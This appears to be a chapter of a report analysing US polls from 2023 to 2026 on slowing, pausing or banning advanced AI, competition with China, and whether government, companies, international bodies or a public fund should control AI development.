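The best evidence that foreign competition narrows the majority comes from the Politico poll. Respondents preferred a pause by 48 to 31 per cent, but the same people were split when asked about slowing down at the risk of falling behind other countries. The size of the change is unclear because "split" could mean anything from a tie to a lead of several points. Among Trump's voters, 40 per cent wanted to continue and almost half put the country's lead above the risks, which suggests that support for continuing rose by less than ten points. But the two questions differed in more than whether they mentioned other countries.

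These results are consistent if people respond differently to a reason to hurry than to a drawback of being careful. Fox told voters that moving quickly could keep the United States ahead of China, and support for care was no lower than in its later question. Public First and Change Research told people that being careful might let the United States fall behind, and the majority for care seems to have shrunk. Respondents who hear only the reason to hurry can assume that a careful country will stay ahead anyway. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few polls. Split-sample experiments that vary the argument about China are a better test than comparisons between surveys.

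Many people seem to believe that their country can be careful and still win. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common view was that development should slow down. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

### Good sense against recklessness

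Supporters of faster development can object that these questions are unfair because the careful answer often sounds sensible and the fast one reckless. Almost nobody opposes safety, and few people would choose less data security. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 question linked the careful option to keeping weapons from terrorists. Support for speed would surely have been higher if pollsters had asked people to choose between "ambitious" and "restrictive" development.

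The objection is correct for some of the numbers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the answers change when the alternative becomes more respectable. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. One question offered a choice between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation.

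Other questions in the same survey described the lighter approach more favourably. Respondents preferred a formal review process like the one for new drugs to a "light touch", a phrase that opponents of heavy regulation use themselves, by 68% to 20%. They preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on the opportunities of AI by 69% to 19%. With these descriptions, the less cautious side's share more than doubled, and the cautious side's lead fell from 70 points to about 50.

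The survey's questions about data centres show the same effect more precisely, because the wording of the ban option stayed the same. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 per cent when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative had safety requirements and other guardrails. So 19 points of the support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority for oversight "depends on the question".

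If Gallup's wording had inflated support for rules by the same 19 points, 61 per cent would still have chosen them. There is no way to know whether the effect would carry over from data centres to national policy, but if a majority really preferred speed, the wording would have to have inflated support for rules by more than 30 points to produce Gallup's 80 per cent.

The institute campaigns for caution, and its attempts at balance can also be criticised. For example, comparing AI review with drug approval associates it with a familiar safety system that has a good reputation. The institute's polls alone wouldn't answer the objection.

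Fox's December question is harder to dismiss. Its two answers are about equally long and each includes a reason. The reason for moving fast is to stay ahead of China, which is the most popular argument for speed. "Careful" is still a more flattering word than "rapid", and some people with no particular worry about safety might have chosen the careful answer because they took "effects within the United States" to include job losses. But four times as many voters chose care as speed, and a slightly loaded adjective is unlikely to account for a 61-point lead.

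Politico's question about a pause probably had the wording most favourable to speed, if Irtafax describes it correctly. It offered a choice between great benefits for humanity and a halt to work on more powerful systems. The cautious option still led by 17 points, although it fell short of a majority. The evidence is weakest for the test that advocates of a race would consider fairest, in which people learn that being careful could leave another country ahead. Swartz reports that a majority in this test favoured stricter rules but doesn't give its size, and Goddard reports only that people were split.

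## When slowing, pausing and regulating are also on the list

Only about one American in twenty chose the fastest course in both a campaign group's 2025 survey and a university's 2026 poll, when the question also offered slower development, a pause or a ban. But many more people accept unrestricted development when they can support several policies at once, and most still want their country to compete with China.

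### What respondents read before they chose

The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 US adults offered the most detailed set of options. Bryson Gillette ran it from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It covered "expert-level AI", which is similar to AGI, and "superhuman AI", which is similar to superintelligence. Respondents read a description of each before giving their opinions.

Bryson Gillette described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that can "independently pursue complex goals" and match skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks. Its examples included running a research project without human guidance, treating patients as well as a specialist, and carrying out a company's business plan over several years. Respondents also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on such systems, that supporters expected many benefits and that critics warned of significant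 risks.

They then rated seven benefits as reasons to develop expert-level AI and six risks as reasons not to. Curing diseases ranked first among the benefits, with 83 per cent calling it a good reason, and competing with other countries ranked sixth, at 60 per cent. The risks included mass unemployment, a massive concentration of wealth and power, and systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. Between 59 and 64 per cent called each risk a good reason not to develop expert-level AI.

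Respondents went through the same steps for superhuman AI, which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. The benefits generally impressed fewer people, although they included an end to scarcity, disease, ageing and death. Competing with other countries was a good reason to go ahead, according to 59 per cent of respondents. The possible extinction of humanity and the possibility that AI would become impossible to control were each seen by 66 per cent as a good reason not to.

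A majority accepted each of these arguments, for and against, so the ratings don't show what people wanted to happen. To find that out, the survey needed a question that made them choose between options.

### One answer for each kind of AI

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the main results for expert-level AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the main results for superhuman AI. The table combines both sets of results with Bryson Gillette's totals.

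| When or how to develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Position that the firm calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Remainder, probably unsure | about 4% | about 4% |

Bryson Gillette combines the people who answered "normal business processes" with those who answered "as quickly as possible" and calls them "bought in". The combined share is 17 per cent for expert-level AI and 16 per cent for superhuman AI. The shares for "normal business processes" are these totals minus the "as quickly as possible" shares. The firm's summary puts the bought-in share for expert-level AI at just under one in ten, which contradicts its detailed results.

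The share of people who said "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. The shares for the conditional and ambiguous positions were each 6 points lower, and the combined share for the two permissive answers hardly changed. So the idea of an AI that surpasses everyone seems to harden the views of people who already have doubts, but put off few of those who want development to go ahead.

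The institute describes the 5 per cent as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This is questionable, because the answer "normal business processes" describes how companies develop AI now at least as well. Across both answers, 17 per cent accepted something like the status quo for expert-level AI.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, went further in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", including the 11 per cent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business and the 16 per cent whose position was ambiguous. A more defensible figure is the 64 per cent who said "never" or "only once it is proven safe".

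Even those people didn't necessarily object to competition between countries. None of the positions in the table mentions a rival, and someone who wants proof of safety may also want American companies to provide it first. People may also have had different ideas of what counts as proof. Requiring something like a drug trial would delay development, while requiring a guarantee that nothing can go wrong would be close to a ban.

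About half of respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, although only 5 per cent wanted something like this.

### Supporting several policies at once

The same survey asked people whether they supported or opposed various approaches to advanced AI, and they could support as many as they liked. According to the Future of Life Institute, 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12 per cent opposed it. Support was about as high for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment, while 64 per cent supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe.

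At least 37 per cent of the sample must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. These people may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards.

Support for unrestricted development is harder to reconcile with the list of options respondents were given. Bryson Gillette reports it for the groups that supported it most: 52 per cent of people who work in AI or machine learning, 46 per cent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 39 per cent each of technology workers, people who use AI every day and people who did badly on a quiz about what AI can already do.

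The quiz results put limits on the share of the whole sample that favoured unrestricted development. The firm divided everyone into high, moderate and low scorers, and only the low scorers appear among the groups keenest on it, so overall support must have been below their 39 per cent. It must also have been at least 6 per cent, because the low scorers made up 15 per cent of the sample. More people therefore supported unrestricted development among the low scorers alone than supported "as quickly as possible" in the entire sample.

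Much of the difference comes from letting people support more than one approach. Among AI workers, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, and slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. More than half therefore supported each, so some must have supported both, even though the two policies contradict each other. Some respondents may have been agreeing with whatever they read, or may have wanted strict rules for dangerous systems and none for the rest.

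The same is true of the low scorers. Only 23 per cent of them chose either of the permissive answers for superhuman AI, although 39 per cent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. So at least 16 per cent supported unrestricted development in one question but chose a more cautious answer, or no definite one, in the other. Many of these answers may not reflect real opinions, since people who know little about AI are less likely to have thought about how it should be developed.

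The wording also matters because "unrestricted" refers to rules, while "as quickly as possible" refers to speed. A respondent who dislikes regulation but sees no need to hurry could support unrestricted development and then choose normal business processes from the menu.

### A campaigner's questions

The obvious objection to this survey is that its sponsor wanted a particular result. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reports that the institute conducted the polling alongside an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Transformer, which discloses that the institute funds its publisher, reports that the institute organised the letter.

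The survey's language resembles the letter's. The letter calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The survey's most popular answer is close to the letter's safety condition, and the firm sorted people by whether they were "bought in". It looks as if the survey was partly meant to show that the public buy-in the letter requires was missing. That doesn't make the answers false, but it gave the institute a reason to prefer some wordings over others.

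Respondents had also thought about extinction, mass unemployment and uncontrollable machines shortly before the policy questions. If the questionnaire followed the order of Bryson Gillette's report, they had also just estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards, wording that strongly implies safeguards are needed.

In the institute's defence, its survey listed at least as many benefits as risks, including an end to ageing and death, which suggests it was not designed only to frighten people. People also need some explanation of superhuman AI before they can say anything useful about it. But everyone read the same lists, so we can't tell how different the answers would have been without them. The institute encourages independent researchers to run more studies of this kind.

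### What independent pollsters found

Quinnipiac University, which was not promoting a campaign, offered Americans a similar choice about the development of powerful AI systems in September 2026. Thirty per cent wanted to pause development until the systems' safety could be assessed, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same purpose. Another 14 per cent wanted to keep the current pace, and 5 per cent wanted to speed up. These figures come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the poll.

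The share favouring speed is the same as in the institute's survey, and the share content with the present course is similar. This is good evidence that the institute didn't produce its 5 per cent by frightening respondents. But Quinnipiac's respondents may also have been thinking about dangers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. If that question came first, it could have made some later answers more cautious.

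Other pollsters have asked only whether AI is developing at the right pace. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is useful because the interviews took place in February, seven months before the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The table compares its results with those of the September AP-NORC poll and the two questions that offered a list of options.

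| Poll | Faster, or "too slowly" | Present course or pace | Slower, paused or stopped, or "too quickly" | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, superhuman AI, autumn 2025 | 5% | about 11% | 64% | about 20% |
| Pew Research Center, AI, February 2026 | 2% | 19% | 63% | 16% |
| El Balad (Quinnipiac), powerful AI systems, September 2026 | 5% | 14% | 77% | about 4% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), AI technology in the US, September 2026 | 8% | about 25% | 64% | about 3% |

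Almost nobody in any of these polls wanted faster development. Pew's 63 per cent is nearly identical to Labow's 64 per cent, which suggests that September's news did little to create the majority who think AI is moving too fast. The comparison is imperfect because Pew had many more unsure respondents, and some people who were unsure in February may have made up their minds by September.

Thinking that AI is developing too quickly is also different from wanting someone to slow it down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Quinnipiac found a larger majority for slowing down, probably because so many people in the Reuters/Ipsos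 poll had no opinion.

Independent surveys find somewhat less support for regulation than the institute's 73 per cent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted AI "strictly regulated". The university surveyed 5,154 adults in July and early August through a non-probability panel. The question covered AI in general, and people may want stricter rules for systems that rival human experts than for the chatbots they use at work.

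Independent polls differ most from the institute's on a pause. In the institute's survey, 64 per cent supported a pause when asked about it separately. In the Politico poll, where the alternative was apparently to continue work on more powerful systems, 48 per cent preferred a pause. Only 30 per cent chose one from Quinnipiac's list of options, which also included slower development. The three questions described a pause differently, but support would be expected to fall in this way if many supporters mainly want more caution and would accept something milder.

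The share who choose speed changes in a similar way when a poll offers more options. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between rapid and careful development, and about two in ten chose rapid. In Quinnipiac's poll, 5 per cent wanted to speed up and 14 per cent liked the current pace, which adds up to 19 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, but perhaps most people who choose speed in a two-way question are content with the current pace and don't want to accelerate.

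### Slower, but still faster than China

In the September survey of Americans by CBS News and YouGov, the most common preference was to slow AI development down, but most respondents still wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. CBS News attributes the lack of support for a complete stop partly to this wish to compete and partly to hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs.

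In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 per cent wanted a pause or slower development, and 69 per cent, according to El Balad, said it was important for the United States to continue competing with China in AI. At least 46 per cent of the sample must therefore have held both views.

The two wishes are easiest to combine if China slows down too. They are harder to combine for people who think China already leads, and those people may not have worked out how their country could catch up while slowing down.

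When forced to choose, most Americans seem to put safety first. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent said safety should take priority over staying ahead in the race to innovate. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, respondents favoured making sure AI is developed safely and responsibly over staying ahead of the rest of the world, by 73 to 23 per cent. Neither result is evidence that Americans would welcome Chinese leadership. At least half of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety first and still considered competition with China important.

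### Banning superintelligence

Polls on a ban have found majorities in favour since 2023. In September of that year, YouGov polled 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 per cent agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent didn't know.

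That result is weaker than it looks, because PC Gamer also describes the question as asking whether regulation should aim at "delaying" superintelligence, and many people who would accept a delay might oppose permanent prevention. The article also equates superintelligence with AGI. If respondents did too, some of them were rejecting machines that only match human abilities.

The newest of these polls, by the progressive polling organisation Data for Progress, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among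 Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans.

The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so it can't show how many people wanted the ban. A voter who liked the pause but had doubts about banning superintelligence forever could only accept or reject both.

The Future of Life Institute's survey, which offered a range of options, suggests there are many such voters. Only 30 per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it after proof of safety. The total, 64 per cent, is close to the shares who supported prevention in 2023 and the bill in 2026. If opinion has been fairly stable, about half the people who support a ban when a pollster offers nothing milder would be satisfied with a conditional one.

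All three polls came from advocacy organisations, and none of the independent polls from 2026 offered a ban on superintelligence as an answer. The closest independent evidence is Public First's finding that only 23 per cent of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. This makes it quite plausible that a majority opposes building it now. It does not show how many people would ban it permanently, since people can think something is a bad idea without wanting a law against it.

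## Companies, a government programme or a partnership

Surveys have also asked who should be in charge of advanced AI. Americans tend to prefer partnerships and international bodies to private companies or the US government alone, but many trust none of these options. Their answers also depend on the role. Far more want the government than the companies to have the final say in safety disputes, and a majority support public ownership of half of the AI companies' stock, but Americans have only moderate trust in the government to run the systems itself.

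### Whom Americans would trust to run it

In the spring 2025 survey that measured support for American leadership, RAND also asked people whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, the US government, private firms, a foreign government, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

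"None of the above" was the most popular answer, followed by the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

The paper also reports that more than half of respondents chose one of the two partnerships, but this apparently means more than half of those who picked an arrangement, so the share of the whole sample could be much lower. For example, if a third of people chose "none of the above", a bare majority of the rest would be about a third of everyone. At least about a fifth of the sample must have chosen "none", because each partnership was less popular than that option. If "none" had received 20 per cent, the partnerships together would have received less than 40 per cent, which is not a majority of the remaining 80.

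Both partnership answers could also mean several things. Sargent and colleagues had in mind multinational arrangements as different as an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that member states would fund jointly, like the European one for particle physics. Respondents chose from short labels, and some may have thought of multinational companies. A public-private partnership could be entirely American. Adding the two answers therefore doesn't show how many people want countries to cooperate, and someone who wants the United States to win could have chosen either.

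### What goes with each answer

Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model, a standard method for studying a choice between several answers that have no natural order. It compares each answer with "none of the above":

ln(P(answer) / P(none)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P is the probability that someone chooses an answer, and each x is a characteristic of that person, such as their sex or how important they think it is to monitor AI. The fraction on the left is the odds of that answer against "none". If x₁ rises by one and the other x's stay the same, the logarithm rises by b₁, so the odds are e^b₁ times as high.

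For the multinational partnership, the coefficient on the importance of monitoring is 0.208, so each additional point on that rating multiplies the odds of choosing the partnership over "none" by e^0.208, or about 1.23. If a respondent who rates monitoring at 5 is equally likely to choose the partnership and "none", an otherwise identical respondent who rates it at 10 would be about 2.8 times (e^1.04) as likely to choose the partnership as "none".

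The table shows the paper's coefficients for the four main arrangements as multipliers of this kind. "No clear effect" means the coefficient was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Difference between respondents | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point more on the importance of monitoring AI | 1.23 | no clear effect | 0.91 | 1.12 |
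| One point more on the importance of US leadership | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| One point more of concern about Chinese leadership | no clear effect | no clear effect | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Man, compared with woman | 1.38 | 2.57 | 2.58 | no clear effect |
| Income $50,000–$99,999, compared with under $25,000 | 2.44 | 2.55 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Income $100,000 or more, compared with under $25,000 | 2.25 | 2.93 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
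| Millennial, compared with Generation Z | no clear effect | no clear effect | 7.80 | no clear effect |
| Generation X, compared with Generation Z | 1.72 | no clear effect | 4.22 | no clear effect |
| Baby boomer or older, compared with Generation Z | 1.75 | no clear effect | 3.85 | no clear effect |

Households with incomes between $25,000 and $49,999 did not differ clearly from the poorest group on any answer. Millennials and Generation X were less likely than Generation Z, the youngest adults, to choose a foreign government. The multipliers for private firms are probably large because very few of the youngest adults chose firms, and they do not show that firms were popular among older adults.

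The model has 60 coefficients besides the intercepts. Even if none of these characteristics mattered, about three would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The weaker results, such as the effect of monitoring on support for the US government, therefore deserve some caution.

Sargent and colleagues take the monitoring result as a sign that people consider multinational partnerships particularly good at robust governance. But people who cared more about monitoring were also more likely to choose the US government. Subtracting two arrangements' coefficients compares them directly. Each additional point on monitoring multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by only e^(0.208 − 0.111), or 1.10, but the odds of choosing the US government over private firms by 1.23. Concern for monitoring seems to turn people against leaving AI to companies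 more than against their own government.

Worry about China had the opposite pattern. Each additional point of worry multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.14 and the odds of choosing private firms by 1.11. It did not clearly reduce the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, and people who thought American leadership was important were also more likely to choose one than to choose "none". These results give little support to Sargent and colleagues' suggestion that tension between the two countries may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States.

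A more serious weakness is that the model doesn't include political party. Donald Trump was president when people answered, so "the U.S. Government" probably appealed more to Republicans. If Republicans were also more worried about China, party could explain some of the apparent effect of that worry. The model also omits education, which may explain some of the apparent effect of income.

### Distrust or no opinion?

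Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or did not want to give one, and conclude that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences about who should manage advanced AI. This is partly a guess, because RAND's list had no "don't know" option, so people who had never thought about the question had to choose the same answer as people who had thought about it and trusted nobody.

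The regression gives their reading some support. People who rated American leadership as more important were more likely to choose each of the other answers over "none", including a foreign government and "no oversight necessary". Since wanting the United States to lead is hardly a reason to trust a foreign government with AI, a likelier explanation is that people who care who leads in AI are more willing to give an opinion about who should run it.

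But people who don't want anyone to build advanced AI would also have given leadership a low rating and chosen "none", the only suitable answer for them on RAND's list. A sizeable minority holds this view. In the Future of Life Institute's survey later that year, 17 per cent answered "never" for expert-level AI and 30 per cent for superhuman AI.

The same survey suggests that both kinds of people exist. One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, according to Bryson Gillette. The share was 35 per cent among people who had never used AI and 31 per cent among those who said they knew nothing about it, and many of these people may have had no opinion. But it was also 30 per cent among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects, and about a quarter among those who did best on the survey's AI quiz, whose answers ignorance doesn't explain well. RAND's "none" is therefore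 probably a mixture, and the survey can't show how much of it is distrust.

### Running AI and keeping watch over it

RAND asked who should "manage and operate" AI systems, but Sargent and colleagues mostly describe the results as views about oversight. They chose this wording because they thought the public would find it easier than a question about how to design institutions, and because many proposals for governing AI would limit who may run the most powerful systems.

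Operating AI and overseeing it are different jobs. Most people are happy for an airline to fly planes but want someone else to inspect them. A respondent who wants companies to operate AI under strict government supervision would have to choose "private firms", which the paper would count as support for oversight by industry.

The survey may have added to the confusion. Just before the trust question, respondents rated how important it was for a "responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit, to oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities. Seventy-eight per cent gave this a 6 or higher. The trust question then included the answer "no oversight necessary", which makes sense only if the question is about oversight. Some respondents probably chose who should operate the AI, while others chose who should supervise it.

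GovAI (2019) asked Americans separately whom they trusted to build AI and whom they trusted to manage it. University researchers and the US military were the most trusted to build it, at 50 and 49 per cent, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Technology companies and non-governmental organisations were trusted more than the government to manage it. Americans therefore trusted the military to build AI but had doubts about the government managing it. Opinions may have changed, because the survey predates ChatGPT, but nothing suggests that people have stopped distinguishing between the two jobs.

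People can also want the government to have the final say without trusting its judgement more than a company's. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should have the final say when companies and the government disagree about AI safety. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 49 per cent chose the government and 15 per cent the companies, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. But only 30 per cent trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, while 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more and over half chose neither.

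Many people seem willing to give the government the final decision even though they have little faith in its judgement. These attitudes are compatible, since someone has to decide and voters can at least remove a government. Support for government authority over AI companies is therefore a poor guide to whether people want the government to develop AI itself.

### Who should decide whether to build it

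The Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should decide whether and how anyone develops advanced AI. Bryson Gillette reports the same top three for expert-level and superhuman AI: international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The technology companies developing the systems came fourth on both lists.

The ranking depended on how much people knew about AI. The highest scorers on the quiz put international scientific organisations first and independent ones second, for both kinds of AI. People with middling scores put international scientific organisations first for expert-level AI and national regulators first for superhuman AI. The lowest scorers put the technology companies first. This last group was small, but its answers are consistent with people who know little about a technology finding it easy to leave it to the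 companies that make it, whether or not they trust those companies.

Knowledge is only part of the explanation. People who accepted development through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible, also wanted the companies to decide, and they were more likely than average to claim advanced or expert knowledge of AI. They may favour the companies because they approve of the direction the companies are taking. People who claim to know about AI also do not necessarily score well on a quiz about it.

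People who chose scientists did not necessarily want a public laboratory to build expert-level AI, because the question doesn't specify what would happen after the decision. An international scientific organisation could decide that such AI is safe enough to build and let Google build it, or decide that nobody should build it.

International bodies were also popular in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 396 American voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. The experts came from around the world and had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. The survey described "advanced AI" as next-generation technology much more capable than the AI of the time, and asked who should manage most of its risks. Respondents had to choose between the companies developing AI,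 national governments, and a single option covering international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations.

More than half of voters and more than half of experts chose the international group. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose companies, so less than 24 per cent of voters and less than 35 per cent of experts chose national governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that voters are more wary than experts of leaving the matter to governments.

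Weighting made the voter results less precise. The design effect was 2.8, so the 396 voters gave about as much precision as 141 unweighted ones, and the margin of error for a share of 50% was about 8 percentage points. The international answer's lead over companies is too large to be due to chance, but a majority of all voters may not have favoured it. The study can't show whether voters preferred companies to governments.

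Some features of the questionnaire favoured the international answer. That answer combined three kinds of institution, while each alternative was a single kind. Respondents had also just rated 18 dangers, most of which cross borders, including a US–China arms race, terrorism and human extinction. They could not choose "none", so people who trusted nobody had to pick the least bad answer. The expert sample was also narrow, as fewer than 2 per cent of the 8,000 experts the researchers invited by email completed the survey.

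International options did well in all three surveys, but the options differed: a partnership that might run AI, scientists who might forbid it, and a mixture of treaties and campaign groups. They mainly have in common that neither the US government nor a company is in sole charge, so it would be a stretch to conclude that most Americans want a particular international institution.

### Owning the companies

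A government can also gain influence over AI by buying or taking shares in AI companies. In June 2026, as President Trump was proposing a partnership with AI companies, Fortune (2026) cited a Cato Institute estimate that his administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in stock. The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that Schena (2026) describes as a way to save for the long term and stabilise the economy.

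Verasight asked about this proposal in its June 2026 survey and did not name Sanders to a random half of respondents. Of that half, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 82 per cent among Democrats, 77 per cent among independents and 59 per cent among Republicans. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 69 per cent. Unless people outside the three groups were much less supportive, at least 44 per cent of the sample would have to be Republican.

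In the half that heard Sanders's name, 64 per cent supported the plan, five points fewer than in the other half. That difference is about as large as chance alone could produce between two groups of this size. Even if the difference is real, most of the support evidently doesn't depend on who proposed the plan.

Gizmodo calls the plan "diet nationalization". That fairly describes the ownership, but a fund that owns half of a company does not have to run it. The fund could vote on every major decision or only collect the profits, and supporters may have had either in mind. Many may have seen it mainly as a way to share the money. The 69 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people want civil servants to direct the development of AGI.

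Support for public ownership is much lower when pollsters ask about companies in general. The table compares the Verasight result with four others, none of which was about AI.

| Poll | What the public or the government would own | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Half the stock of AI companies, through a public fund | 69% |
| The Washington Times, August 2025 | A stake in national-security companies that receive taxpayers' money | 62% |
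| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | A stake in Intel | 43% |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | A significant stake in a private company | 23% |
| Opinion Today (CNBC), July 2026 | A portion of US-based companies | 19% |

The two middle rows come from the same survey of voters (Napolitan News Service, 2025). In it, 56 per cent disapproved of significant government stakes in principle, yet more favoured the recent Intel deal than opposed it. Voters did not seem to want the government to keep its stake for long, since 43 per cent wanted it to sell the stock as quickly as possible and 32 per cent did not.

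Support for government stakes in companies also seems to be higher when pollsters name a benefit for taxpayers. The Washington Times (2025) reports majority support for stakes in companies that are important to national security and receive public money. According to Opinion Today's summary, CNBC asked only whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, and 49 per cent said no while 32 per cent were undecided.

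Verasight asked about giving a share to "the American public" rather than the federal government, and its question apparently mentioned no drawbacks, such as possible effects on investment in AI. Support would probably have been lower if it had, but it would have had to fall a long way to reach the 19 per cent who accepted government ownership in general.

### What trust in the government leaves out

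None of these answers is a good measure of support for a Manhattan Project. The programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024 would combine public money, private contractors and the aim of reaching AGI first. RAND's respondents could choose "the U.S. Government" without wanting any of these, and some may have pictured a cautious public laboratory that was not racing anyone.

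Supporters of the commission's programme could also have chosen "a public-private partnership", which describes it at least as well because it would rely on private contractors. The share for the US government, though low, therefore measures how many people prefer the state to every other operator on the list, not how many support such a programme. People who worried more about China were more likely to choose the government, so those who chose it probably include some of the programme's natural supporters.

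The same problem affects a "CERN for AI". Some people who chose a multinational partnership might welcome a joint laboratory, while others might want inspections of private ones. Their support could also depend on whether China would be a member, which RAND's answer option left open.

Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) reports a poll that found "significant support" among Democratic voters for nationalising AI, along with health care and railways. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that favours the policy, and "significant support" may not mean a majority. The result also covers only Democrats, the voters most likely to approve of public ownership. In Verasight's survey, support for the stock transfer was 23 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, and full nationalisation might well divide the parties more.

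Pollsters more often ask about the government as a regulator. *AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, contains 35 questions, and none offers a government-run programme or public ownership as an option. Respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent, but companies would still build the systems under either option.

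Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes from its own research that voters want the government to protect Americans and level the playing field, but are not asking it "to run the industry". This fits RAND's finding of moderate trust in the US government. But voters who have heard only about regulation have had little reason to consider a government programme, and their support might rise or fall if they learned what it would cost and who would be in charge.

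## Shared rules between companies, allies and rivals

Most Americans want AI companies to follow common rules, and far more favour developing AI with allies than alone. But no poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked them about an AI treaty, common safety standards or a joint slowdown with China, so the best clues to their views on such agreements come from questions about autonomous weapons, computer chips and relations with China in general.

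### One set of rules for every company

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97 per cent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security needed rules, but they disagreed about who should write them. Vigers and Lall report that 54 per cent wanted the US government to make rules for the companies developing AI, 53 per cent wanted the companies to work together on a shared set, and 16 per cent would let each company make its own.

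These shares add up to 123 per cent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. At least 7 per cent must have chosen both the government and a shared set of rules from the companies, and the overlap may be much larger. The two answers are compatible, since a government can require companies to test their systems and leave the technical details to an industry body.

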